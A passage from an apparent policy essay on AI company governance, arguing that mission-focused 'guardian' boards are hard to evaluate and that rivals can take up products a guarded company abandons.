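Accidents would be a better measure, but serious ones may be too rare to compare. If an ordinary AI company had a 1% chance of a catastrophe each year, and a good mission controller halved it, two ordinary companies would together average about 0.2 catastrophes in ten years and two well-controlled ones about 0.1. The most likely number in both cases is zero, so a decade of observation would probably not reveal that the controllers had halved the risk.

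### When a rival takes the opportunity

A controller that keeps its own company to its mission may still achieve little outside it. Fried and Reiter argue that if only one or two AI companies have guardians, the others will rush to take up the profitable projects those companies abandon. Engineers can also take an abandoned project to a rival or start a company to pursue it. Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's staff in 2023 showed how quickly they could move.

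Suppose a product would earn its developer $500 million and do $1 billion of harm to the public. If the controller blocks it, there is a 90% chance that a rival will sell the same thing to the same customers. Blocking it therefore prevents only $100 million of expected harm and costs the company $500 million. A mission-only director should usually still block the product, but a director who balances the mission with profit could easily decide that the loss is not worth it.

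This problem does not affect every safety decision. If OpenAI had stopped the tests that led to the attack on Hugging Face, no rival would have carried out that attack instead. Better security for a company's own models also prevents harm that rivals would not otherwise cause. Restraint therefore achieves more when the danger comes from a company's own carelessness than when it comes from a product that several companies can build.

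Most companies will probably remain without guardians. Fried and Reiter expect few firms to adopt guardians whom investors cannot remove, and Gioino reports that Sutskever and Murati did not adopt a guardian structure at their new companies. *Amoral Drift* similarly argues that investors and employees can move to less careful companies if they think the warnings about AI are exaggerated, and that citizens who take those warnings seriously should not leave the problem to private arrangements. Toner and McCauley, two of the directors who dismissed Altman, wrote in The Economist in May 2024 that AI companies must not govern themselves.
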